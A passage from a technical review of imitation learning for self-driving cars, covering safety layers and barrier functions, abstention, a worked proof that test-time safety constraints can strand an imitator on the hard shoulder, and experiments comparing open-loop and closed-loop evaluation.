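| Limits on other road users | Maximum speed and acceleration | Braking no harder than b′, and reasonable behaviour otherwise | Limits that the designer builds into h |
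| A safe start | One safe action with a fallback | A safe gap | h ≥ 0 |
| Vehicles behind | Left out | Responsibility of the driver behind | Left out unless h includes them |
| Duration of the guarantee | T steps, or longer if the fallback ends in a lasting safe state | Unlimited | Unlimited |

Some researchers learn h from data when they cannot write it down. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) tested this in a simulated driving task in which the policy alone avoided collisions in 41% of runs. The learned barrier functions matched the high safety rate of a comparison filter while changing the policy's actions less. These are experimental results, and a proof would also have to show that the learned h is valid.

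### Stopping when the recordings run out

The guarantees so far cover collisions, but not whether the imitator has any basis for its choices. Ahmed and colleagues address this for robot arms by making h positive only where the camera can see the goal and the policy can recognise it. A recovery controller then keeps the arm in this familiar region. A car cannot always stay in such a region, but it may be able to come to a stop when it leaves one.

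Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, analyse imitators that may abstain partway through a drive. Engineers have complete recordings from one environment, say dry roads. From another, say snowy roads, they have only the demonstrator's states, as in dashcam footage that shows where a driver went but not how she steered. The imitator must rarely abstain on dry roads, and on snowy roads its cost up to the moment it abstains must not be much higher than the demonstrator's.

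The algorithm starts with all the policies that reproduce every recorded action. One policy drives while a small set of others, the validators, compute what they would do in the same state. The car continues while they all agree and stops at the first disagreement. Policies that agree on every dry-road recording may steer differently in snow, and it is impossible to tell from the recorded actions which is right.

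A few validators are enough because of symmetry. If K validators and one hidden policy are drawn at random from the same distribution, the chance that the hidden policy is strictly the first of the K + 1 to disagree with the driving policy is at most 1/(K + 1), or 1% for 99 validators. The demonstrator is not a random draw, but Goel and colleagues use a theorem from game theory to show that some way of choosing the validators achieves the same bound against every candidate, averaged over the recorded snow drives.

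For a deterministic demonstrator, the stopping rate and the extra cost, as a share of the maximum cost, both shrink roughly like √(log|Π|/n) with n recordings of each kind. As in the bound of Foster and colleagues, the horizon matters only through the size of Π and the maximum cost of a drive. For the earlier controller, with 1,000 parameters of 16 bits each, about 4.7 billion recorded drives of each kind would guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the car stops in under 1% of dry-road drives and that its added probability of crashing before it stops in snow is below 3%. If the demonstrator's choices vary, halving both the stopping rate and the extra cost can take up to 32 times as many dry-road recordings under the general bound.

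This theorem assigns no cost to stopping and ignores whatever happens afterwards. Goel and colleagues give the example of a car that meets a blizzard and "safely pulls over". In a second version, the demonstrator takes over immediately and the cost counts to the end of the drive, so the imitator must not leave her in a hopeless position. A passenger who has been reading cannot take over immediately, and if she needs five seconds, a car at motorway speed travels 150 metres in that time. Neither version generally limits how often the car stops in snow, so a car that stopped on every snowy drive could satisfy both.

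On a road, abstention is safe only if a fallback manoeuvre is ready and ends in a safe place. An emergency stop in a traffic lane may not be safe. Suppose a driver follows 30 metres behind the car at 30 metres per second, takes 1.5 seconds to react, and can brake as hard as the car does. She travels 45 metres before she starts braking, so she hits the car. Geiger and Straehle's guarantee still holds, because it leaves out vehicles behind the car.

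If the car brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the compromise that *Tackling Occlusions* uses in its evaluation, the driver behind would be able to stop in time if she can brake at 6. But the car then takes 7.5 seconds to stop instead of five, and a neighbouring vehicle that can accelerate sideways at 1 metre per second squared could move 28 metres sideways in that time, instead of 12.5. The further ahead the car must predict other vehicles, the more often its plans fail the check.

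Continuing to follow the van, as *SanDRA* suggests, avoids a stop in traffic and suits an imitator that does not recognise the road layout but can still measure its distance from the van. It does not help if the sensors have failed. The hard shoulder is usually a better place to stop than a traffic lane, though an imitator that has never learned to leave the shoulder may be stuck there.

### Whether the worst case makes cars too cautious

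Other drivers rarely behave as badly as they could, and a car that prepares for the worst may be unable to merge or turn across traffic. Geiger and Straehle concede that worst-case safety can cause excessive caution, and that human drivers "often achieve surprisingly good trade-offs". The assumed limits matter a lot in the RSS formula, where raising the van's maximum braking from 8 to 10 metres per second squared increases the safe gap from 23 to about 35 metres. With no limit, the van could stop instantly, and the gap becomes 80 metres. If vehicles are 5 metres long, a lane moving at 30 metres per second can carry about 3,800 an hour with gaps of 23 metres, but only about 1,300 with gaps of 80.

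One reply is that only the fallback has to be safe in the worst case. The car may plan to merge expecting other drivers to behave normally, as long as it has a safe fallback if they do not. It checks again at every step and usually does not need the fallback. This makes worst-case checking much less restrictive than it sounds, but it does not help in dense traffic where no safe fallback exists.

Many designers therefore also leave out behaviour for which another driver alone would be to blame. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) finds this approach in both RSS and reachability analysis, and considers it enough to guarantee that a car will not cause a collision within the next one or two seconds. The approach lets traffic flow, but the proof covers fewer collisions, and blame can be hard to assign. *Feasible Action Space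 Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) argues that RSS can misattribute responsibility when a vehicle departs from the prescribed response in a way that helps others.

Another option is to relax the assumptions as the car becomes more certain about what the people around it will do. *Safety with Agency* (2025) warns that such methods do not clearly define when they are valid, and often fail more. Its own filter, for motor racing, keeps the formal analysis and changes the human driver's actions as little as possible. This can make interventions less abrupt, though it does not reduce the danger of an unsafe gap.

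Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the limits. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) similarly treats the line between assertive and aggressive driving as dependent on what a particular society accepts. If a regulator sets b′ at 8 metres per second squared instead of 10, cars can follow 11 metres closer, but the proof does not cover cases where the vehicle ahead brakes harder than 8 metres per second squared.

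## An example in which constraints added only at test time are costly

Because the collision proof for a safety layer holds whatever the network outputs, engineers can attach the layer to a car whose imitator trained without it. Geiger and Straehle's Theorem 1 shows that an imitator that matches the demonstrator almost perfectly by itself can do very badly with the layer attached. The gap between its cost and the demonstrator's can grow with the square of the horizon until it nears the largest possible value. In the example that proves this, the car pulls onto the hard shoulder and stays there, without ever breaking the safety constraint.

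The theorem's assumptions favor the layer. There are finitely many states and actions, and the demonstrator's cost c* depends only on the state. The demonstrator always acts safely, and the layer changes only actions that the demonstrator never takes.

### Five states

The demonstrator always follows another car at constant speed and at more than a safe distance. Each of the example's five states records how far the controlled car is ahead of the demonstrator's position, how much faster it is going than the demonstrator, and whether it is in the lane or on the side strip (the hard shoulder, on a motorway). The demonstrator is always at (0, 0, lane). At each step, the position changes by the current speed difference, and the speed changes by the chosen acceleration. c* is 0 in the demonstrator's state and 1 in the other four.

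The imitator, trained without the layer, errs only in the demonstrator's state, where it accelerates with a small probability δ. This takes it to (0, 1, lane), where its position is still right but its speed is one unit too high. One step later it is at (1, 0, lane), which is unsafe because it is too close to the car in front. Braking at (0, 1, lane) cannot prevent this, since the change in position depends only on the car's current speed. The imitator then returns through (1, −1, lane) to the demonstrator's state. It passed through these states during training and learned to recover from them every time.

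With the layer attached, the slip can still happen because the car can still safely pull onto the side strip afterwards. At the next step, that is its only safe action, so the layer imposes it. Neither the imitator nor the demonstrator has ever been on the strip, and the imitator did not learn in training how to leave it. In the example, the car stays there until the end of the drive.

The imitation error ε does not rule this out. It is the total variation distance between the occupancy distributions of the demonstrator and the imitator without the layer. In each slip, the imitator takes four steps that the demonstrator never takes, one in the right state with the wrong action and three in the wrong states. The distance is 4δ/(1+3δ), which is at most 4δ, so choosing δ = ε/4 gives an imitator within any desired ε. Since neither driver visits the strip, ε is the same whether the imitator would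 stay there forever or leave at once.

### How the cost grows

With the layer attached, the car is still in the demonstrator's state at step t only if it has not slipped in t chances, which has probability (1−δ)ᵗ. The chance that it has left by then is

1 − (1−δ)ᵗ.

A car that has left is on the strip, or one step away from it, and never comes back. Since every step away from the demonstrator's state costs 1, this probability is also the expected cost of step t. Adding it up over the drive gives a total of

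vᴼ = T − (1−δ)(1 − (1−δ)ᵀ)/δ,

where O marks the imitator with the layer attached only at test time. The demonstrator's total cost is zero. Without the layer, the imitator spends a share 3δ/(1+3δ) of its time outside the demonstrator's state, so its cost is T times that share.

For δ = 0.001, which corresponds to ε = 0.004, the expected costs are:

| Horizon T | With the layer | Without the layer | Ratio |
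|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.3 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 3.0 | 123 |
| 10,000 | 9,001 | 29.9 | 301 |

At ten steps a second, the longest of these drives lasts about 17 minutes, and the car spends 15 of them on the hard shoulder. The earlier toy imitator, which also had a cost of 368, had never learned to recover. This imitator had learned to recover, but its route back passed through an unsafe state, so the layer blocked that route.

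Between 100 and 1,000 steps the cost rises 75-fold, which is close to the hundredfold rise of a quadratic. Between 1,000 and 10,000 it rises only 24-fold, because by then most cars are already stranded, and a stranded car adds just 1 per step. The theorem covers both stages. For every horizon of at least two steps,

|vᴼ − vᴰ| ≥ ι × min(εT², T) × ‖c*‖∞,

where ι is a constant that depends on neither ε nor T.

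Geiger and Straehle prove the two stages separately. Suppose first that δT is at most 1, so the car slips at most about once per drive. Then (1−δ)ᵏ is at least (1−1/T)ᵀ for every k up to T, which is at least ¼. The chance that the car has slipped by step t is the sum of the chances of a first slip at each earlier step, so it is at least tδ/4. Summing over t gives a cost of at least δT²/8, or εT²/32.

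If δT is more than 1, the second half of the drive is enough to bound the cost. By then the chance that a car has never slipped is at most e⁻¹ᐟ², or about 61%, so at least 39% of cars are away from the demonstrator's state at each of those T/2 steps. The cost is therefore at least 0.19T. Geiger and Straehle do not work out a value for ι, but these calculations show that 1/32 is small enough.

### What the layer buys for that price

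Attaching the layer can make an imitator costlier by an arbitrarily large factor, because the ratio in the last column of the table has no upper limit. For the ratio to grow without bound, ε must shrink and T must grow. With T fixed, reducing ε towards zero raises the ratio only to (T+1)/6, and with ε fixed, longer drives raise it only to about 4/(3ε). The total cost of a drive is still at most T times the largest cost per step.

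The comparison also depends on a cost function that assigns the same cost to a step on the hard shoulder as to a step dangerously close to another car. The imitator enters the unsafe state about once in every 1,000 steps without the layer, and never with it. For a drive of 1,000 steps, the layer is worth having for anyone who considers one such approach at least as bad as 370 steps, or 37 seconds, on the shoulder. If the unsafe state meant a collision, nearly everyone would choose the layer. The theorem shows that the layer can ruin the imitation, but not that it makes the car less safe.

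The expected cost grows quadratically only if the car stays stuck for a long time compared with the drive. Suppose the car has a 5% chance of returning at each step it spends away from the demonstrator's state. The expected cost then falls from 368 to about 19 at T = 1,000, and from 9,001 to about 196 at T = 10,000. In general, if the chance of returning at each step is r, the expected cost is at most δT/r, which is linear in the horizon. With a 5% chance, the car spends an average of two seconds on the shoulder, but a car that has to wait for a gap in motorway traffic may take much longer. If it takes a minute on average, the expected cost at T = 1,000 is still about 244.

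Engineers could therefore remove most of the cost with a small addition, such as recordings of drivers rejoining the motorway or a hand-written routine for doing so. But they would have to know in advance that the layer will send the car to the shoulder. The example has only one such place, whereas in traffic a layer that chooses among evasive manoeuvres could leave the car in many unfamiliar positions, such as straddling two lanes or stopped at an angle behind a lorry.

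### Would training produce this imitator?

The lower bound shows only that, for every ε, some imitator within ε of the demonstrator gets stuck when the layer is attached. It does not show that GAIL, or any other method, would return that imitator. Ross and Bagnell's example for behaviour cloning had the same weakness. As in their example, a single recording is enough to learn the task perfectly, because the demonstrator here stays in one state and always takes the same action.

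The slip is plausible. Geiger and Straehle use a Gaussian policy in some of their experiments, and a Gaussian gives every range of accelerations some probability, however well the policy is trained. Such a policy slips occasionally on any sufficiently long drive. After a slip, a neural network that has never seen the hard shoulder might steer back into the lane because the scene looks enough like a lane change, or it might do nothing, and ε cannot be used to predict which.

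The example also depends on the layer counting the strip as an acceptable way out, which is why it allows the slip. If the layer accepted only continuations that stay in the lane, it would block the acceleration, because no such continuation is safe after the slip. If it then substituted the demonstrator's action, the car would never leave the demonstrator's state and its cost would be zero.

In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) build a filter along these lines for robot arms that learn from demonstrations recorded without any safety mechanism. They argue that filters which steer the arm around a moving obstacle push it into states the demonstrations never covered. Their filter changes only the timing, slowing or stopping the arm along the path the policy has already planned, so a stopped arm waits at a point it would have passed through anyway.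 They also leave velocity out of the policy's inputs, because otherwise stopping could itself give the policy an unfamiliar input.

This approach is riskier on a motorway. An arm that pauses halfway to a box is usually in nobody's way, but a car that stops in its lane may be hit from behind. A stricter layer that never lets the car use the hard shoulder may also have no safe action left when swerving onto it is the only way to avoid a crash. Such a layer may forbid actions the demonstrator took, which breaks an assumption of the theorem.

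To check for this problem in their own imitator, engineers can run it in a simulator without the layer and count the drives in which the layer would have replaced at least one action. A drive is the same with and without the layer until the first replacement. So if a share q of drives contains a replacement, and the cost per step is between 0 and 1, adding the layer raises the expected cost by at most qT. In the example with T = 1,000, q is 63%, so the limit is about 632, while the true increase is 365. If q were one in 1,000, the increase would be at most 1.

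### The upper bound

Geiger and Straehle also prove that the damage is never worse than quadratic:

|vᴼ − vᴰ| ≤ (4ε/ν) × T² × ‖c*‖∞.

Here ν is the share of time that the demonstrator spends in the rarest state it visits. The bound also requires the imitator, driving without the layer, to visit every state that the demonstrator visits.

The proof converts a bound on the difference between the two drivers' occupancy distributions into a bound on the difference between their action probabilities. If the occupancy distributions are within ε of each other, the differences in action probabilities, weighted by how often the demonstrator is in each state, add up to at most 4ε. In the worst case, all of the difference is in the rarest state, where the unweighted difference can be as large as 4ε/ν. The layer cannot increase this difference, because it moves probability only away from actions that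 the demonstrator never takes, and all of that probability already counts toward the difference. The two drivers' distributions over states therefore move apart by at most 4ε/ν per step. After t steps they differ by at most t times that amount, and adding up the costs over the whole drive gives the T² in the bound.

Dividing by ν makes the bound useless for traffic. Suppose the rarest situation in the demonstrator's driving occurs in one step every 1,000 hours, so that ν is about one in 36 million. For a drive of 1,000 steps, the bound is vacuous unless ε is below 7 × 10⁻¹². Describing the traffic in finer detail loosens the bound further, because it divides the same driving time among more states. Even in the five-state example, where ν is 1, the bound for 1,000 steps is 16,000, although a drive that long can cost at most 1,000.

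It is possible to do without ν. The factor comes from allowing the demonstrator to be in its rarest state at every step, which contradicts the meaning of "rarest". Averaged over a drive, the demonstrator is in each state exactly as often as its occupancy distribution says, so the average difference in action probabilities is at most 4ε, or 2ε as a total variation distance. This is the error measure in the behaviour-cloning bound of Rajaraman and colleagues. Applied to the imitator with the layer attached, their bound gives

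vᴼ − vᴰ ≤ 2εT²

for costs between 0 and 1, if both drivers start in the same way. With ε = 0.004 this is still vacuous for drives of more than 125 steps, but it no longer depends on how rare any state is. In the worst case, attaching the layer after training thus reduces adversarial imitation to the kind of guarantee that behaviour cloning has.

### Training with the layer in place

The alternative is to train the imitator with the layer already attached, so that every action it takes in the simulator passes through the layer first. For this case Geiger and Straehle use the linear occupancy bound: if the resulting imitator's occupancy distribution is within ε of the demonstrator's, then

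|vᴵ − vᴰ| ≤ 2εT‖c*‖∞.

With ε = 0.004 and T = 1,000, the gap is at most 8, compared with 368 in the example. The paper presents this as the advantage of training with the layer over adding it only at test time.

A sceptic can object that the two results start from different assumptions. The derivation of the linear bound does not involve a safety layer, and it assumes that the policy which will drive the car matches the demonstrator. Theorem 1 assumes this of the policy without the layer, which will never drive the car. The occupancy bound also applies to the stranded imitator. When T = 1,000, that imitator's occupancy distribution is about 0.37 away from the demonstrator's, and the version of the bound for costs between 0 and 1 gives a gap of at most 369, which is almost exactly the actual gap. So the theorem does not show that training with the layer leads to a lower cost than training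 without it, given the same recordings and computing time.

The same ε is also much harder to reach with the layer. To be within 0.004 of the demonstrator over 1,000 steps, an imitator that never returns from the hard shoulder could slip only about once in 125,000 steps, compared with once in 1,000 for the imitator without the layer. If the imitator with the layer still slipped once in 1,000 steps, it would have to return from the shoulder after about three steps on average.

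Training with the layer at least works towards the right target. Each time the car strands itself in the simulator, the GAIL classifier receives a long run of states that the demonstrator never visits and labels them all as the imitator's. The policy update then favours slipping less often and leaving the shoulder sooner. The imitator needs no demonstration of leaving the shoulder, because it can learn by trial and error that returning to the lane makes its driving look more like the demonstrator's. Without the layer, the car never reaches the shoulder in training, so more training of the same kind would not help. The target is also attainable in principle, because the layer does not change the demonstrator's actions and a perfect copy of the demonstrator would therefore stay perfect with the layer attached.

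This is a good reason to expect an advantage, but it does not prove one. Geiger and Straehle acknowledge that adversarial training is prone to instability and that the layer's complexity can make this worse. The car also has to try leaving the shoulder often enough to learn how, in a simulator that models the shoulder and the passing traffic realistically.

To get the linear bound, engineers need to measure a small ε for the complete system, however they trained it. If they attach the layer after training, they can still run the combined system in a simulator and compare its occupancy distribution with the demonstrator's. In the example, they would find the stranded cars at once. The danger of adding a constraint only at test time is that they may rely on an ε measured before they attached the layer.

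Geiger and Straehle suggest that their results would be even stronger if the demonstrator sometimes acted unsafely, since the layer would then make a bigger difference. That is plausible for the layer added at test time, which would override accurate copies of the demonstrator's unsafe actions as well as mistakes. But the linear bound would also get looser. Suppose the demonstrator is too close to the van in 2% of steps and the layer never allows this. The two occupancy distributions then differ by at least 0.02 however good the training is, and the bound for 1,000 steps cannot fall below 40. Some of that difference comes from the imitator being safer than the demonstrator, but it raises the bound as much as a harmful difference would.

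Behaviour cloning would not benefit in the same way from having the layer during training. The imitator does not drive during training, so the layer never takes it to the hard shoulder. In the recorded states, the layer may correct some of the imitator's errors, but it does that at test time anyway. Adding the layer later also does not weaken the T²ε guarantee, because the guarantee already covers the worst that can follow a mistake.

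A cloned imitator benefits only if its training data includes drives with the layer attached. DAgger could supply this data, including the demonstrator's actions for returning from the shoulder to the lane.

### Reinforcement learning under a perfect filter

Reinforcement learning has a more optimistic result about training with a safety layer. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent trained with a perfect filter performs, in the long run, as well as the best policy that never fails.

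Their definition of a "perfect" filter starts with a set of failure states, such as collisions. They then take the largest set of non-failure states in which some policy can keep the system forever, whatever happens. An action is safe if every state that could follow it is in this set. A perfect filter replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action unchanged, so it is the least restrictive filter that prevents all failures.

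The theorem assumes that the drive is endless, with later rewards discounted. It also assumes that rewards are bounded and that the dynamics, the rewards and the filter do not change over time. Under these conditions, the theorem guarantees three things. First, if every training episode starts inside the safe set, the agent never fails, even during training. Second, any algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges with the filter in place, provided its usual conditions still hold, such as trying actions often enough. Third, if the learned policy comes within some margin of the best possible reward in the filtered environment, then the same policy, run through the same filter, comes within that margin of the best policy that never fails.

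The last part follows from comparing two agents, one that may choose only safe actions and one that may choose any action but has its unsafe choices replaced with safe ones by the filter. Because the filter leaves safe actions unchanged, both agents can carry out exactly the same set of actions in every state. The best achievable reward is therefore defined by the same equation for both, and because that equation has only one solution, the reward is the same.

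Oh and colleagues describe the agent as "agnostic to the safety filter" because it needs no information about the filter. The filter is still active throughout training, rather than added at the end, and the agent experiences its effects as part of the environment. The stranded car illustrates why the theorem doesn't cover a policy trained without the filter.

The theorem's margin is also a stricter condition than a small imitation error. It has to hold from every safe state, including the hard shoulder, and a policy that is close to the best possible from the shoulder must be able to leave it. Imitation error is an average over the states that occur in a drive, so it can be tiny even for a policy that cannot leave the shoulder.

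The most important difference in imitation is that the reward is unknown. A reinforcement learner on the shoulder receives a poor reward at every step and can learn from it. An adversarial imitator has only the classifier's score for how closely its driving resembles the demonstrator's, and a behaviour-cloned imitator has nothing to learn from outside the recordings. The standard of comparison also differs, because Oh and colleagues compare the agent with the best policy that never fails, while an imitator is supposed to match the demonstrator. With the filter attached, the imitator can match a demonstrator who is always safe. If the demonstrator is sometimes unsafe, the filter forbids some of the behaviour the imitator is meant to copy, and the recordings do not show what the demonstrator would have done instead.

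"In the long run" also leaves out how long training takes, which depends partly on the design of the filter. Many filters replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Suppose the highest safe acceleration is 1 metre per second squared. Proposals of 2, 3 and 5 then all become 1 and have identical consequences, so the learner gets no sign that 2 was the closest to safe. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing and prove that the best achievable reward is the same whether the designer treats the filter as part of the environment or as the last step of the policy. In both cases, aliasing can remove the signal that would move an unsafe proposal back towards the safe set.

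A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the squared distance between the proposed action and the one the filter substitutes. In the stranding example, this penalty would also discourage the original slip, because the slip leads to a correction one step later. But the learner would no longer optimise exactly the original reward. Geiger and Straehle's layer avoids the most extreme form of aliasing, because it maps different proposals within an unsafe box to different actions.

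Their layer is not a perfect filter in the sense of the theorem. It rejects safe actions in boxes that it cannot certify, and its output can depend on the time and on earlier steps as well as the current state, because it has a finite horizon and a stored fallback. With a filter that is too strict, the argument of Oh and colleagues would establish only that the agent approaches the best policy the filter allows. Perfect filters are hard to compute because, according to Oh and colleagues, the standard numerical method does not scale beyond six continuous state variables, and a car among several other vehicles has more than that.

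The filter must also stay the same after training. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that an agent trained under a filter may come to depend on it and perform poorly without it. Tightening the filter can also cause problems. Suppose engineers train an imitator with a filter that assumes other vehicles brake at no more than 8 metres per second squared, and a regulator later raises the figure to 10. In the earlier motorway example, the safe gap grows from 23 to about 35 metres, so the constraint on gaps between those distances applies only at test time. An imitator that learned to follow at 25 metres never triggered the old filter, but the new one will intervene as soon as the car settles at that distance.

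## Experiments on imitation error and crashes

The theorems assume a small imitation error, which engineers usually estimate by giving the network a recorded scene and comparing its output with what the driver did next. This is called open-loop evaluation because the network's outputs never move the car. In closed-loop evaluation, the network drives, normally in a simulator, and its actions affect the situations it faces next. Open-loop tests are cheap and endanger nobody, so they would be very useful if the networks with the smallest errors also crashed least.

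### Similar errors, different driving

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 networks in the CARLA simulator on up to 80 hours of driving by a program. The networks only steered, while the program controlled the speed. The researchers measured each network's mean squared steering error on held-out recordings, then had it attempt 25 trips through an unfamiliar town in unfamiliar weather. Among the half of the networks with the lowest error, the correlation between error and the share of trips completed was only 0.39 in magnitude. Leaving out the worse half narrowed the range of errors, which probably weakened the correlation, but an engineer choosing between good candidates faces the same narrow range.

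Two of the networks had similar average errors, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. A large but brief error has little effect on the average.

The correlation rose to 0.77 when the recordings included images from two side cameras, which show roughly what a car sees when it is pointing the wrong way. This fits the theory of compounding error. Codevilla and colleagues also compared error measures. They varied six training choices, such as the amount of data, and checked for each choice, in each of two towns, whether the model with the lowest error was also the best driver. It was in 6 of the 12 comparisons when they used squared error, and in 10 when they counted how often the steering was wrong by more than a tenth of the correct angle.

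Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, found that open-loop evaluation ranked their models in the wrong order. They trained a network on 26 million examples of human driving, about 60 days' worth, using a map-like picture of the scene instead of raw camera images. One version was trained only to imitate. The final version also trained on altered recordings, in which the car was up to half a metre off its path and then returned to it, and was penalized for overlapping other vehicles or leaving the road. For a random half of the training examples, they switched off the imitation objective, leaving only the penalties and related objectives.

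On 10,000 recorded examples, the pure imitator had a smaller error than the final version. In simulation, the pure imitator recovered in none of the 20 tests that started with the car out of position on a bend, while the final version recovered in all of them. In 20 tests with a parked car in the way, the final version hit it in 10% and the pure imitator in about half.

The intermediate versions show that a penalty does not automatically prevent crashes. The network still hit the parked car about half the time when trained with the altered recordings, with or without the penalties. Only switching off imitation for some examples made a clear difference. But that version was not the best in every test. Behind a slow vehicle, it twice tried to pass too aggressively and grazed the edge of the road.

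### The best forecaster could not see other cars

nuPlan, a benchmark built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving, scores the same planners in both ways. The open-loop score, out of 100, measures how closely a planner forecasts the human driver's path over eight seconds. The closed-loop score covers 15 seconds of simulated driving and rewards progress, comfort and distance from danger, with heavy penalties for at-fault collisions and leaving the road. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared planners on 1,118 scenarios. In one closed-loop test the other vehicles repeat their recorded paths, and in the other they react to the car.

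| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, replayed traffic | Closed-loop score, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of the human driver's path | 100 | 94 | 80 |
| PDM-Open, learned | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Urban Driver, learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN, learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| Intelligent Driver Model, hand-written rules | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed, hand-written rules | 42 | 93 | 92 |
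| PDM-Hybrid, PDM-Closed plus a learned forecast | 84 | 93 | 92 |

PDM-Open had the best open-loop score of any planner, although it receives no information about other vehicles. Its only inputs are the car's own motion and the centre line of its route. The Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following formula from 2000, predicted human driving poorly but drove better than every purely learned planner. Reducing its maximum acceleration from 1 to 0.1 metres per second squared raised its open-loop score from 38 to 48 but lowered its closed-loop score in reactive traffic from 77 to 54.

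PDM-Hybrid drives the same way as PDM-Closed but gets double its open-loop score. The simulated car follows only the first two seconds of each plan, and PDM-Hybrid's learned part changes only the rest.

These results do not contradict the theorems. An average distance over eight seconds is not the error in any of the four bounds, and it penalises a planner for choosing a different but equally safe lane. The bounds also guarantee little until the error is very small, and none of these planners came close to that. The results are, however, evidence against choosing a planner by its open-loop score. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that it is still unclear whether such tests reflect driving on the road, and finds similar problems in open-loop scores that estimate future collisions.

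### Adding a penalty for crashes

*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), a study led by the driverless-car company Waymo, tested several training methods on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. The researchers cut the recordings into ten-second segments and used a classifier to pick out those most likely to end in a collision or near miss. They counted a segment as a failure if the simulated car touched another object or left the road.

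Their own method combines behaviour cloning with reinforcement learning. The reward penalises the car for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road, and the car learns everything else about driving from the imitation term. They compared this method with behaviour cloning, reinforcement learning and MGAIL, a relative of GAIL. They trained all four methods in the table on the most difficult tenth of the segments.

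| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of segments | Failures, all segments | Distance covered, relative to the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Adversarial imitation (MGAIL) | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Behaviour cloning with reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, the combined method failed 38% less often than adversarial imitation and 55% less often than behaviour cloning. Over all segments, adversarial imitation had the lowest failure rate, though its lead over the combined method was about the size of the variation between training runs. Penalising crashes therefore helped most where the recordings were least useful for training. The penalty also made the car slower, but Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost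 distance without greatly increasing failures.

Adversarial imitation also beat behaviour cloning on both sets of segments without any explicit penalty. This agrees with the case for matching the demonstrator's whole distribution of states and actions, but Lu and colleagues did not measure the distance between the learned and demonstrated distributions, so their experiment does not test the linear bound.

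*DriveDPO*, a more recent comparison, starts from a weakness of squared error. If a human driver stopped two metres behind a van, a plan that stops four metres behind it and a plan that touches it have the same error. The network chooses among 8,192 fixed four-second paths. Its first training stage favours paths that are close to the human driver's and also score well under a set of safety and progress rules. The second stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from language-model training. It samples paths from the network, picks out the best one and the low-scoring one closest to the human's path, and shifts probability from the low-scoring path to the best one.

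On NAVSIM, a benchmark with about 12,000 test scenes and a maximum score of 100, the network scored 82.5 with imitation alone, 87.2 with the rules alone and 88.8 with both. DPO raised the score to 90.0. Most of the improvement came from staying on the road, where the score rose from 91.2 to 98.1. The score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose only from 97.6 to 98.5. With the rules alone, the collision score was 95.3, lower than with imitation alone, so copying people contributed to safety. A different network, DiffusionDrive, reached 88.1 using only human recordings, which suggests that better imitation could achieve much of the gain.

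NAVSIM is a weak test of compounding error, because it simulates one four-second plan per scene and the other road users do not react. The rules used in training are also NAVSIM's scoring rules, so part of the gain may come from fitting the benchmark's scoring. The network also drove in closed loop on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short simulated routes. It completed 30.6% of them without a violation, compared with 30.0% for the best other method, a difference of one or two routes. That comparison did not include an imitation-only version of the network, so it cannot show what the safety training added.

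### Whether a small error grows or shrinks

The theory of compounding error depends on what happens after a small mistake, which these driving tests do not measure directly. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) measures this in twelve simulated robot-arm tasks. At many states, the experiment perturbs one action by about the policy's usual error and compares the result with an undisturbed run. After the perturbation, the arm either carries out the rest of its planned actions without feedback or follows the trained policy, which reacts at every step.

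Goyal calls a state stable if the fitted trend at least halves the deviation over the measurement period, and unstable if the trend at least doubles it. Either trend must be statistically distinguishable from noise. Over 24 steps of blind execution, between 0% and 5.5% of states were stable, depending on the task and where the states came from. Between 3% and 31% were unstable, and the rest were unresolved. Stable states were even rarer when the policy could react. Almost no states had an error that grew under blind execution but clearly shrank when the policy could react.

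The share of unstable states depends heavily on the measurement period. Over eight steps, it was between 40% and 85%, because deviations typically grow quickly at first and then level off. This pattern is less severe than the steady exponential growth in the worst-case theorems. Errors may also fade slowly in some of the unresolved states. A deviation that shrinks by 2% per step loses 38% over 24 steps, which is too little to count as stable. The measurements therefore don't refute the stability assumption that Zhang and colleagues make for action chunking, but they give it little support.

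None of the twelve tasks involves driving, so the percentages are not evidence about cars. An arm pressing a part into a socket responds to an error differently from a car on a dry road, and a car's sideways drift does not level off unless something corrects it. In driving too, plain imitation probably does not reliably teach a policy to correct its own errors. ChauffeurNet's pure imitator had this weakness when it failed all 20 of its recovery tests. Engineers could repeat Goyal's measurement for cars by disturbing the steering at thousands of points in a traffic simulator.

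Other failures that look like compounding error may come from the demonstrator. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) trained robot arms to act from only the two latest frames. When the demonstrators had habits that depended on earlier events, such as pauses of varying length, the arms often hovered or repeated a movement without ever moving on to the next step. Three rounds of DAgger-style corrections did not fix this. Compounding errors mattered much more when there were only 100 demonstrations. Arms with a longer memory performed best when they reacted often.

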